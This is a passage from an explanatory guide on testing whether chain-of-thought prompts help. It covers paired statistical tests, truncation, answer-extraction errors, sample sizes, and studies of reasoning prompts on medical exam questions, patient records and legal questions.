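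The results above come mainly from puzzles, school arithmetic and general tables, so a clinic or law firm would need to measure translation errors on its own cases. The most informative check is for someone who knows the field to compare a sample of the extracted values or formulas with the original text before looking at the final answers. It also helps to count code that fails to run separately from code that runs but gives a wrong answer. Failed runs call for a simpler notation or a fallback, while wrong answers from working code usually come from errors in translating the case, which a better solver can't fix.

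## Testing whether a prompt helps on your own task

A published gain depends on the questions, model and scoring rule used to measure it, so anyone who wants to use a prompt has to test it on their own task. The clinic, for example, could collect dosing orders with verdicts that a pharmacist has confirmed, run its current prompt and the new one on all of them, and look at the orders where the results differ.

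### The procedure

1. Fix everything except the prompt. Record the exact model version, the thinking setting, the temperature and the output limit, which is the largest number of tokens a reply may contain. Test through the interface that staff will use, because, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) warns in its title, scores from a programming interface may not hold in a chatbot.
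2. Write a fair prompt for direct answering. If the new prompt asks for the daily total and then "Answer: yes" or "Answer: no", the direct prompt should contain the same order, the same limits and the same two endings, and leave out only the working. Run the bare question as well.
3. Run both prompts on the same questions. Save every reply in full, with its length and whether it ended by itself or hit the output limit.
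4. Count the rescues, which are questions that the new prompt turns from wrong to right, and the harms, which it turns from right to wrong.
5. Test whether the difference between rescues and harms is larger than chance would produce.
6. Check the answer extraction by hand, starting with the rescues and harms and then taking a random sample of the other replies.
7. Report the cost of each prompt next to its accuracy, including the number of calls, the input and output tokens, and the time per question.

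### Rescues, harms and a test

If the new prompt produces *R* rescues and *H* harms on *n* questions, its gain in accuracy is

gain = (R − H) / n.

Questions that both prompts get right, or both get wrong, don't show which prompt is better. The exact McNemar test therefore uses only the rescues and harms. If the prompts were equally good, each of these questions would be as likely to be a rescue as a harm, like the toss of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

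p = 2 × [C(R+H, 0) + C(R+H, 1) + … + C(R+H, m)] / 2^(R+H)

Here *m* is the smaller of *R* and *H*, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If *R* and *H* are equal, p is 1.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, provide a good example. They gave 60 mathematics questions to Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a small reasoning model, with an output limit of 2,048 tokens. One prompt asked for full step-by-step reasoning, and the other for at most three short lines of it. The model answered 28 questions correctly with the full prompt and 40 with the concise one. There were 14 rescues and 2 harms, so the gain was (14 − 2) / 60, or 20 percentage points. The p-value is

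p = 2 × (1 + 16 + 120) / 65,536 ≈ 0.004.

This was one of seven comparisons, and a researcher who runs seven independent tests of useless prompts has about a 30% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Zhang and Zhang used the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The corrected value is 7 × 0.0042 ≈ 0.029, which is still below 0.05, while none of the other six comparisons was significant after correction. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 8 to 32 points, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

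### Answers cut off at the limit

The test shows that the concise prompt raised Phi's score, but it can't show why. With the full prompt, 34 of the 60 replies hit the output limit, compared with 21 for the concise prompt. Sorting the questions by how the two replies ended gives a likely reason for the gain:

| Full prompt | Concise prompt | Questions | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | Finished | 13 | 12 | 0 |
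| Cut off | Cut off | 21 | 2 | 2 |
| Finished | Finished | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| All questions | | 60 | 14 | 2 |

In 12 of the 14 rescues, the full reply had been cut off and the concise one had finished. The two prompts did equally well on the 26 questions where both replies finished. The concise prompt may have helped only by letting Phi reach an answer before it ran out of tokens.

One way to check this is to raise the token limit. On 60 new questions, the concise prompt again raised the number of correct answers at 2,048 tokens, from 37 to 45. At 4,096 tokens, both prompts got 46 right, and each got three questions right that the other got wrong. But in two repeat runs at the higher limit, the concise prompt gained 11.7 and 8.3 percentage points, though neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three runs, the average gain was 18.3 points at the lower limit and 6.7 at the higher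 one. The limit therefore seems to explain much of the gain, but perhaps not all.

Zhang and Zhang also kept the full prompt but reserved the last 128 tokens for an answer. If the reasoning reached that point, a program stopped it and asked for the final answer. This raised the number correct at the 2,048-token limit from 38 to 50, or to 51 when the prompt warned the model in advance. The concise prompt reached 41, which was not significantly different from either of those results after correction, but shortening the reasoning through the prompt was clearly not the only way to get the gain. Reserving tokens for the answer also raised input from about 6,400 tokens to about 60,000 or more, because the second call had to process the earlier reasoning again.

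If one prompt produces more cut-off replies than the other, it is best to raise the limit until they are rare and run both prompts again. Where cost or speed makes a higher limit impractical, the shorter prompt may still be the right choice, but the report should say that this prompt helps the model finish within the limit.

### The same prompt on another model

A prompt can reverse its effect when the model changes. Zhang and Zhang compared an ordinary chain of thought with the terse Chain of Draft and with a variant they call Key-Step Draft. Each row covers the same 120 mathematics questions:

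| Model | New prompt | Correct with chain of thought | Correct with new prompt | Rescues | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Chain of Draft | 83 | 98 | 20 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Chain of Draft | 88 | 56 | 5 | 37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chain of Draft | 69 | 60 | 15 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Key-Step Draft | 88 | 88 | 10 | 10 |

In this experiment, the output limit was 4,096 tokens for Phi and 2,048 for Qwen. On the 60 new questions, where both models had a limit of 2,048, Chain of Draft raised Phi's score from 37 to 43 correct and lowered Qwen's from 48 to 33. Each model's score moved in the same direction as before, but only Qwen's loss was significant after correction, so the evidence that Chain of Draft harms Qwen is stronger than the evidence that it helps Phi.

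The replies help to explain such reversals. The concise prompt asked for at most three short lines of reasoning. Qwen typically replied with four or five tokens, little more than an answer, and its score on the new questions fell from 42 to 12. Phi, trained to reason at length, typically wrote more than 900 tokens and never kept to three lines. The same prompt in effect made Qwen answer directly and Phi shorten its chain of thought somewhat.

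More elaborate methods can also fail to work as designed. Reflexion has a model judge its own answer and try again if it finds a mistake. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, the smallest model judged all its answers correct and never retried, so the method was just a single chain of thought. This was clear from counting the retries and would not have been clear from the score alone.

The last row of the table shows why a test should report rescues and harms separately. Qwen scored 88 with both prompts, yet 20 questions changed between right and wrong. If the clinic saw the same pattern, 20 of its 120 orders would get a different verdict with no change in accuracy. Someone would have to read those orders, because a harm that approves an overdose matters more than a rescue that spares the pharmacist an unnecessary check.

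If prompts fail on different questions, a system could in principle score higher by choosing the better prompt for each question. On MATH-500, Qwen's best single prompt answered 72.6% of the 500 questions correctly, while at least one of six prompts was right on 86.0%. The 86.0% figure relies on the answer key to identify correct answers, so a working system would need another way to choose among the prompts' answers.

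### Extraction that favours one prompt

Written steps contain more numbers, letters and category names than a direct answer, so a scoring program has more chances to pick the wrong one. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports three accuracy figures for the same set of GSM8K replies from Qwen3-8B: 90.4% when the program took the last number in each reply, 87.9% when it took the number after four hash marks, and 54.6% when it searched more loosely for phrases and equals signs.

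Extraction errors can create or hide a gain if they affect one prompt more than the other. The first draft of *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reported that writing out steps greatly lowered scores on MMLU and a school science test. The scoring program had taken the first standalone capital letter from A to D as the answer, and chains that discussed the options in order usually mentioned A first. With a corrected program, the steps made almost no difference on either test, and the paper withdrew its main finding.

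Preet and colleagues found a similar problem with a technique that has the model write its own practice questions before answering. The program that reads the replies could pick out the answer to a practice question instead of the final one. When it took the first answer in the reply instead of the last, this technique's accuracy changed by more than 30 points and every other technique's by at most 0.2.

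Small differences in how answers are formatted can distort a test's results. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a test in which a misleading hint appeared to lower the number of correct replies from 154 of 400 to 0 of 400. Every reply marked wrong contained the right answer, followed by a source marker that the prompt had requested. Once the researchers removed the marker, all 800 replies counted as correct.

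Text classification has the same weakness. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), a program searched Claude's responses for the names of news categories in a fixed order, starting with "world", and often matched that word in the middle of the reasoning. Correcting this raised Claude's measured accuracy from 27% to 86%. At the clinic, a chain might include "this is not urgent" before the label "routine", and a program that searches for "urgent" first would record the message as urgent.

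Comparing how often extraction fails under each prompt helps catch such errors. *Code-Guided Reasoning for Small Language Models* (2026) found many more extraction failures in replies written with the help of generated code than in direct answers. It also helps to test the program on replies whose answers are known. *Sample More, Reflect Less* put the correct answer to each benchmark question into artificial replies in six slightly different formats and confirmed that the program recognised all of them. This test catches formatting problems, but the program can still misread real replies, for instance when they name two candidate answers.

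The choice of what to count as an answer can change the size of the gain too. Zhang and Zhang scored the same Phi replies to their 60 new questions in three ways:

| What counts as correct | Full prompt | Concise prompt | Rescues | Harms | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program finds the right answer anywhere, even in unfinished reasoning | 37 | 45 | 8 | 0 | 13.3 |
| The program finds it outside the marked reasoning | 32 | 44 | 12 | 0 | 20.0 |
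| A reviewer judges that the reply commits to it | 44 | 48 | 6 | 2 | 6.7 |

With the reviewer's judgements, the p-value is 0.29, so the gain could easily be due to chance. One of the researchers made these judgements by checking labels that an AI had drafted, with the names of the prompts hidden. The judgements are not an independent standard, and four replies remained uncertain. Still, reading the replies halved the apparent gain, mostly because the program had missed more correct answers under the full prompt.

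### Unequal computation

Any method that writes much more text, as tree search does, needs to be compared with a baseline that uses the same number of tokens. *Sample More, Reflect Less* counted every token each method generated, including critiques and discarded attempts, then found the accuracy of a simple vote over independent chains using the same total.

On 150 GSM8K questions, for example, a debate between three copies of Qwen2.5-3B scored 86.7%, against 83.3% for one chain of thought. But the debate used about nine times as many tokens, and a vote with that many tokens scored 89.0%, though its lead over the debate was within the margin of error. In 36 such comparisons, no method did significantly better than voting with the same number of tokens, and in 10 the method did significantly worse. The models were small and the tasks mathematical, so these methods might do better with larger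 models or on other tasks, but the same comparison takes little compute to run on any task.

Counting only output tokens can understate the computation used by a method that rereads its own work. When a model chose the best of its eight solutions, it had to reread all eight and used about 1.3 input tokens for every output token, compared with about 0.3 for voting. Counting input tokens as well made this method look worse relative to voting on all the tests with the two smaller models.

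### A baseline that reasons, or may not

If a model reasons even under the direct prompt, the gain from written steps will look too small. The length of its replies usually shows whether this is happening. When Zhang and Zhang told Phi to give only the answer, half of its replies still exceeded about 1,400 tokens. Preet and colleagues found that GPT-5 still reasoned on 18.2% of questions when they requested no reasoning, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4 did not reason on any.

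In their results on ten multiple-choice tests, asking for steps raised average accuracy from 48.3% to 52.7% for eight models that had not otherwise been asked to reason. For four models that reasoned without being asked, average accuracy was 70.8% with direct answering and 70.7% when the prompt asked for steps.

A direct prompt that forbids the model's usual working can exaggerate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting. If the model scores much higher with the bare question than with the direct prompt, it is worth reporting the gain over each.

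### Tuned prompts and leaked questions

If you choose the best of several prompts on a set of questions, its score on that set overstates how well it will do later, because some prompts win partly by happening to suit those questions. In one example from Zhang and Zhang, a concise prompt got 27 of 30 questions right, while an ordinary chain of thought got 24. On the other 470 questions, the concise prompt got 322 right and the ordinary one 339, so an apparent gain of 10 points became a loss of about 4. You can avoid this by writing and choosing prompts on one set of questions, then testing the chosen prompt once on a separate set.

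Public benchmarks also carry the risk that the model saw the questions during training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) checked for this by giving models only the beginning of each MATH-500 question. Given 60% of the text, one model reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and another in 3.8%. Given 80%, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still produced the correct answer 63.8% of the time.

A leaked question can distort a comparison in either direction. If the model has memorised the answer, direct answering does well and written steps seem unnecessary. If it has memorised a full solution, asking for steps may help it reproduce that solution. The clinic can avoid most of this problem by using its own recent, unpublished orders. If it has to use a public test, it can cut the questions short in the same way and see whether the model completes them.

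### Variation between runs

The same prompt can give different answers on another day, even at temperature zero. Zhang and Zhang repeated 960 requests with the same settings and random seed. Only 230 replies had identical text, and 78 changed between right and wrong. The concise prompt's gain on Phi at the lower limit was 13.3, 18.3 and 23.3 points in three successive runs.

A simple check is to run the old prompt twice and count the "rescues" and "harms" between the two runs, which can only be random. If a new prompt causes about as many changes as repeating the old one, most of its rescues and harms may be noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of test, comparing two samples from the same model to confirm that its method finds no difference where none exists.

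Averaging several replies to each question also reduces the noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose, because it changes the model's behaviour and can make the results depend more on which questions are in the test. Ten replies to each of 60 orders still give a sample size of 60, because each order contributes one average. The McNemar test needs a single right or wrong result for each prompt on each question, so a paired bootstrap that keeps both prompts' scores for each question together is better for averages.

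### How many questions to use

The number of questions needed to detect a gain depends on how often the two prompts disagree. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the standard formula for paired tests. With one right-or-wrong answer per question from each prompt, it becomes

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) / δ².

Here δ is the true gain and *d* is the share of questions that are rescues or harms. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent and that there is only one comparison. For a gain of 3 points, δ is 0.03, and the results are:

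| Rescues | Harms | Share that change | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1% | 5% | about 430 |
| 6.5% | 3.5% | 10% | about 870 |
| 11.5% | 8.5% | 20% | about 1,740 |
| 21.5% | 18.5% | 40% | about 3,480 |

A pilot run gives a rough value for *d*. In the worked example with Phi, 16 of 60 questions (27%) changed. At that rate, a 60-question test can reliably detect only gains of about 18 points or more.

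Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gain takes 969 questions, but under more favourable assumptions. The scores are exact probabilities of a correct answer, spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores. These assumptions give a variance of 1/12 for the difference, instead of the 1/9 in the paper, which would lower the figure to about 730 questions. But if each question gets only one right-or-wrong answer per prompt, the same assumptions imply that 42% of questions would change between right and wrong, and the test would need about 3,600 questions. Collecting several replies per question makes up part of the difference. On a test of 198 questions, going from one reply per question to ten lowers the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7.

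Sample-size calculators designed for two separate groups can give the wrong number of questions for a paired test. Kotawala considers accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, for which a paired test needs 1,028 questions. Adjusting the per-group size that three common tools give for the correlation produces 515, about half that number.

A test needs a larger sample when its questions are related. Ten orders for one patient, or ten questions about one contract, may all go wrong for the same reason, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error three times as large. The clinic should therefore collect orders from many patients and, when it calculates the margin of error, redraw each patient's orders as a group.

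A test that is too small can easily miss a useful gain. On MATH-500, a prompt that asked Gemma to check its work corrected 41 answers that an ordinary chain of thought got wrong, but lost 21 that it got right. The net gain of 4 points on 500 questions was not significant after correction for 15 comparisons. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) makes the same point about tests with 200 questions, where a result of "no significant difference" may establish very little. Reporting the interval around the gain is more informative. If the clinic's interval runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 8, the prompt might still be worth using, and the next step is to collect more orders.

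## Exam questions and patient records in medicine

An exam question summarises a case tidily and offers a few possible answers. A patient record is long and full of abbreviations, and the task may simply be to find a diagnosis or a drug dose in it. Chain-of-thought prompting has helped some models with exam questions, mostly when combined with worked examples and voting, but it lowered most models' scores in the largest study of patient records.

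### Exam questions before reasoning models

Most of this research uses three sets of questions. MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedMCQA draws on entrance exams for Indian medical schools. PubMedQA contains yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts, which the prompt includes.

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, tested InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. They compared direct answering with five ways of asking for steps, without worked examples:

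| Method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 46.0% | 44.0% | 73.2% |
| Chain of thought, average of five prompts | 46.1% | 40.4% | 59.9% |
| Vote over the direct answer and the five chains | 50.0% | 42.4% | 70.4% |

Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference on MedQA and lowered accuracy on the other two. The largest loss, 13 points, was on PubMedQA, where the model has to read a text and draw a conclusion, much as it would with a patient record. Medical wording such as "like a medical expert" did not significantly improve on the plain "Let's think step by step".

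The team then gave Codex five worked examples with written steps and took a vote over 100 chains per question. Codex scored 60.2% on MedQA, up from 52.9% without examples and about two questions above the pass mark of 60%. A single chain was still no better than direct answering for either model, so the written steps alone did not produce the passing score.

Google's early medical models also combined several methods. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022) introduced Med-PaLM, for which clinicians helped write worked examples with reasoning, and the researchers used voting on the multiple-choice tests. Med-PaLM 2 used "ensemble refinement", in which the model samples several chains and reads them before writing a better answer. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that this reached 85.4% on MedQA. On the clinical knowledge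 questions in MMLU, however, the model scored 88.3% with ordinary examples, 88.3% with chains and a vote, and 88.7% with refinement, a gain of one question out of 265.

### Medprompt

Both Google models had extra training for medicine. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, asked whether prompting alone could do as well with GPT-4, a general model. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

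1. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each question in a training set. A program discards every chain that reaches the wrong answer.
2. For each test question, the program finds the five stored questions closest to it in meaning and puts them in the prompt with their chains.
3. GPT-4 answers five times, with the options in a new random order each time, and the most frequent answer wins.

As with Auto-CoT, the model could copy errors from its own examples. The filter reduces that risk, but a chain that reaches the right answer by faulty reasoning still passes.

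Medprompt scored 90.2% on MedQA, compared with 81.4% in an earlier test of GPT-4 with five examples that showed only answers. When Nori and colleagues added the parts one at a time, written steps contributed 3.4 points, and worked examples and the shuffled vote contributed 2.2 points each. They call these contributions approximate because they depend on the order in which the parts are added. Written steps therefore helped GPT-4 more than they had helped InstructGPT, but they accounted for less than half of the gain.

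GPT-4's own chains also worked better as examples than those experts wrote for Med-PaLM 2. With five fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using its own chains and 83.8% using the experts'. GPT-4's chains were longer and more detailed, so the difference may be due to their length as much as to who wrote them.

Nothing in the method is specific to medicine. Compared with prompts that contained no examples, it raised average accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on the medical tests and 7.3 on eight other sets of questions, in subjects such as engineering, accounting and nursing. The team also kept a fifth of the medical questions hidden until the prompt was final. Average accuracy was 91.3% on these and 90.6% on the rest, so the team had not simply tuned the prompt to the questions it could see.

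### What reasoning models changed

A year later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt and no examples. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) also reports that the model scored 98.2% on 275 questions from a Japanese licensing exam, compared with 92.7% for GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt. The exam took place after o1-preview's training data cutoff, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers.

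Only some parts of Medprompt still helped o1-preview. Adding five examples significantly lowered its MedQA score and also lowered its average score across the benchmarks. A fuller description of the task helped slightly. Voting across runs with shuffled answer options still improved the score on every benchmark. Accuracy also tended to be higher when the prompt told the model to take its time than when it claimed an emergency, and the model used more reasoning tokens.

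The remaining gains on MedQA were expensive. Running all the questions cost about $5 with GPT-4o and worked examples (88% correct), $50 with GPT-4o and Medprompt (92%), and $500 with a vote over five o1-preview answers (96%). Each additional correct answer cost about $0.90 in the step from worked examples to Medprompt and $9 in the step from Medprompt to o1-preview. Nori and colleagues suspect that o1-preview had come close to the highest meaningful score, because some MedQA questions have wrong labels or missing information.

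*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared chain of thought with direct answering on exam questions, using nine small open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Asking for steps changed accuracy by a median of −0.4 points and a mean of −4.1. Three models account for nearly all of the average loss: Meditron-7B lost 15.4 points, Llama 3.1 8B lost 12.1 and Qwen2.5 7B lost 10.7. Meditron often lapsed into a fixed template, so its loss may be weak evidence about medical reasoning.

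Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason or Not to*, let Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B decide for each question whether to write out reasoning steps. This took 13% to 45% less time on four medical tests than always writing them. Accuracy changed by −2.9 to +5.7 points, and both extremes came from a test of only 244 questions. When the team asked Qwen for chains of different lengths, accuracy peaked at roughly 200 to 300 words. They did not report scores for always answering directly, which would have been even faster and might have been just as accurate.

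### The study of 95 models on patient records

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from electronic health records, case reports and online consultations. The eight types of task included diagnosing diseases, extracting drugs or symptoms, assigning standard codes, answering questions and writing summaries.

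One prompt told the model to return the answer in a given format with no explanation. The other told it to work step by step and provide a detailed analysis before the result. Neither included worked examples, and the models ran at temperature zero. With requested steps, 82 of the 95 models scored lower. These are the average scores of six models, out of 100:

| Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change in points |
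|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.8 | 43.3 | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.2 | 42.1 | −2.1 |
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 40.7 | −3.5 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B (medical) | 41.0 | 38.1 | −2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.9 | 36.8 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.1 | 36.2 | +2.2 |

Qwen3-4B had the largest gain in the study, 2.2 points, while the medical model BioMistral-7B lost 9.6 points. Many of the 95 models are different sizes or versions from the same few families, so the study has far fewer than 95 independent results, but models from different companies also lost points.

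To see what went wrong, Wu and colleagues looked at four features of the chains:

- **Length.** They sorted the replies of four models by length and compared both prompts on the same cases. The longer the chain, the larger the relative loss from writing it. For GPT-4o, the loss grew from roughly 5% for the shortest chains to 15% for the longest.
- **Overlap with the record.** A program listed the medical concepts in each record and each chain. If the record mentions fever, cough and asthma, and the chain mentions fever, cough and pneumonia, the two share two of four concepts. Models lost less from writing steps when the overlap was higher.
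- **Wording.** Chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations, such as "plt" for platelet count. Chains that led to right answers contained more names of diseases and treatments.
- **Invented or omitted facts.** OpenAI's o3 checked the chains of four models on three hard tasks, one predicting death and two diagnosing diseases. It found unsupported or false claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's chains and 23% to 28% of the other models'. It found that relevant facts were missing from 1.7% to 3.0% of the chains for three models, but from 87.8% for Me-LLaMA-70B, a medical model.

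A clinical expert checked 200 of o3's judgements and agreed with at least 97% of the errors it had flagged. This is good evidence that the flagged errors were real, but not that o3 found every error. The omissions come almost entirely from one model, so they can't explain why the other three lost points.

### Does the loss come from reasoning?

The study tests prompt wording better than it tests the other explanations for the loss. Wu and colleagues wrote four more pairs of prompts, some of which asked the model to reason like a clinician, and ran them on four open models. Every model lost between about 1.2 and 3.4 points with every pair, so a poor choice of wording probably did not cause the loss.

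Chains could also be long because the records are difficult. Comparing both prompts on the same records partly controls for this, because a hard record should lower both scores. But some records may be harder specifically when a model has to write out its reasoning, and nobody assigned the chain lengths at random. The results therefore don't show that limiting chains to, say, 100 words would recover the lost points. The same caution applies to overlap, since direct answering also scored higher on records with high overlap.

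The average score mixes several kinds of task. Extraction tasks require every detail of an item to be right, and the study scores answers and summaries by how many words and phrases they share with a reference text. A model that changes the reference's "metformin 500 mg twice daily" to "metformin, 500 mg, two times a day" loses credit for a correct answer. Copying a dose from a record also needs little calculation, so step-by-step reasoning would probably add little, given the general finding that it helps mainly with symbolic work. The paper doesn't report results for each kind of task, so the loss may be concentrated in copying and summarising, with little or none in diagnosis.

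The study only partly rules out unreadable answers as a cause of the losses. A long analysis gives a model more chances to break the required format or stop before the answer. On the three hard tasks, the study also used o3 to check for incomplete replies, which included those that broke off early, ignored the required format or left gaps in the reasoning. These made up at most 0.5% of cases for GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B, but 96.8% for Me-LLaMA-70B. Unreadable answers therefore probably had little effect on the first three models' scores on those tasks, though they may explain much of Me-LLaMA's loss. The study gives no rate for such failures across all 87 tasks, so their effect on the other 84 is unknown.

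DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also reason before they reply, whatever the prompt asks for, so for them the study compares reasoning alone with reasoning followed by a written analysis. This can't explain the losses of GPT-4o or Llama 3.3, but it limits what we can conclude from the study about reasoning itself.

The published scores allow a better test of that question because they cover eight Qwen3 models with thinking mode both on and off. With the direct prompt, turning thinking on raised all eight scores by about 2 to 6 points. Qwen3-8B, for example, rose from 33.9 to 40.0. Asking it for steps lowered its score from 40.0 to 37.1 with thinking on, and from 33.9 to 33.3 with thinking off. Reasoning before the reply therefore helped these models read records, but a detailed analysis in the reply usually did not.

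The study also reports that weaker models lose more, with an almost perfect linear fit (R² = 0.973). Only five points lie behind it. Wu and colleagues ranked the models by their direct-answering scores, divided them into fifths and averaged the relative loss in each. The trend nearly disappears when the losses in the same groups are averaged in points:

| Models, by direct-answering score | Average relative loss | Average loss in points |
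|---|---|---|
| Top fifth | 5.8% | 2.4 |
| Second fifth | 6.7% | 2.6 |
| Third fifth | 7.2% | 2.4 |
| Fourth fifth | 8.6% | 2.4 |
| Bottom fifth | 9.9% | 1.9 |

The relative loss rises mainly because the weaker models start from lower scores. Relative losses also vary widely between models within each group, from 0.9% to 16.0% in the top fifth.

The study did not try voting or worked examples, which produced more than half of Medprompt's gain on exam questions. It is strong evidence that a plain request for detailed steps is unlikely to improve answers about patient records. It doesn't show that reasoning makes models worse at reading records, and the Qwen3 scores suggest that reasoning helps.

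### Whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

Clinicians may want written steps even if accuracy falls somewhat, because the steps seem to show why a model gave its answer. Xu and colleagues tested whether the steps do show this, in the same 2026 paper that compared small models on exam questions. They took 200 questions from each of four medical tests and made two kinds of change, with 14 models in all.

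For the first kind, they edited the chain, removed its answer and had the model continue from there. Each of the 17 variants cut the chain short, deleted a step, changed a number, inserted an irrelevant remark, swapped neighbouring steps or reworded the text. In the main comparison, which averages five variants, the median change in accuracy across the 14 models was about zero. GPT-4o stayed at 85% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 82%. The two open reasoning models, HuatuoGPT-o1 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, kept their original answer after at least one of three cuts in 93% of cases.

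This test is weaker than it looks, because the model still had the original question and could work out the answer again or detect and correct the damage. No edit replaced the chain's conclusion with a plausible wrong one. Accuracy can also stay equal when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

The second kind of change was to the question itself, which the model then answered from scratch. The 13 variants included changing the patient's age or sex, replacing "presents with" with "does not present with", and swapping "acute" for "chronic". In one example, a question about preventing acute mountain sickness became one about chronic mountain sickness, but Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

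The next table covers 10,615 changes to age, sex, negation or severity, with the 11 open models:

| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentioned the new detail | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Chain did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The answer changed in 19.5% of cases, and in most of those the chain did not mention the detail that had changed. These cases are the most worrying because a reader could not have found the reason for the new answer in the chain. When a language model was used to judge the chains by meaning instead of by matching words, the largest group was 74.3%, so paraphrasing explains little of that group's size.

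Xu and colleagues treat the 72.9% as evidence that the reasoning is "decorative", meaning that it does not determine the answer. But two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so most of the edits did not call for a new answer. A good explanation may leave out a patient's age if age does not affect the treatment. The 72.9% therefore includes some reasonable omissions as well as failures like the mountain sickness case.

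The evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions, and the study did not keep the chains of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 after the questions changed. An additional check, which reordered the answer options, looks unreliable. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy fell from 77.3% to 38.5%, but Medprompt shuffled the options in every run and still gained accuracy with GPT-4. A mistake in matching the new letters to the answer key therefore seems at least as likely as the model depending so heavily on option order.

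Xu and colleagues call a chain "decorative" if it did not produce the answer. Such a chain may still describe the medicine correctly and help a reader check the answer. However, clinicians can't assume that the chain records how the model reached its decision, or that sound written reasoning makes the answer safe.

### Using written steps as an explanation

In the older study by Liévin and colleagues, a medical expert read 50 of InstructGPT's chains. Of the 34 that ended in a wrong answer, 59% contained at least one correct reasoning step and 65% included correctly recalled medical knowledge. Of the 16 that ended in a right answer, a quarter showed wrong or insufficient knowledge. InstructGPT is a weak model by current standards, but a few true statements in a chain are still poor evidence for its conclusion.

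For work with records, it makes sense to request the answer and the explanation separately. The first call can ask for only the answer, with the model's thinking mode on if it has one, and a second can ask for the passages in the record that support it. The explanation then can't lower the accuracy of the answer, though it is a justification written afterwards. A program can catch invented quotations by checking that each quoted passage appears in the record. It won't catch omissions, so someone still has to read the record when a missed allergy or an old diagnosis would matter.

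A clinic can also run this audit itself by changing inputs in ways that must alter the answer. In the dosing order, changing the patient's weight from 70 kg to 60 kg lowers each dose to 900 mg and the daily total to 2,700 mg, within the 3,000 mg limit. The written calculation and the verdict should both change. If the chain still contains 1,050 mg, or correctly reaches 2,700 mg but the verdict stays "no", staff should not rely on the steps as an explanation of the verdict. Testing a few dozen such pairs, covering weights, intervals and limits, would show how often this happens with the clinic's own model and prompt.

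## Law and finance questions

Some questions in law and finance come with everything a model needs to answer them, such as a statute and the facts of a case, or two years of sales figures. Others depend on knowing a precedent or judging whether someone behaved reasonably. If written steps mainly help a model carry out a procedure, they should help more when the prompt supplies the rule or the figures. The results fit this prediction only loosely, and the choice of model seems to matter as much as the kind of question.

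### Issue, rule, application, conclusion

Law schools teach students to analyse a case in four steps, known as IRAC: identify the issue, state the rule, apply it to the facts, and draw a conclusion. In one question from the Japanese bar exam, the statement to assess is that a family court may cancel an order for assistance without any party's request. The question includes the relevant article of the civil code. An IRAC analysis could look like this:

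- **Issue:** Can the court cancel the order if nobody asks it to?
- **Rule:** The article tells the court to cancel the order at the request of the person concerned, a close relative, a public prosecutor or certain others.
- **Application:** The statement describes a court that acts without any such request.
- **Conclusion:** The statement is wrong.

Yu, Quartey and Schilder (2023), in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Prompt Engineering for Legal Reasoning Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 questions of this type from two years of a research competition. They tried IRAC and eight similar schemes by naming the steps in the prompt. These are the numbers of correct answers for some of their prompts:

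| Prompt | 2021 (81 questions) | 2022 (109 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step" | 59 | 82 |
| IRAC | 61 | 77 |
| Topic, rule, explanation, analysis, counterarguments, conclusion | 65 | 78 |
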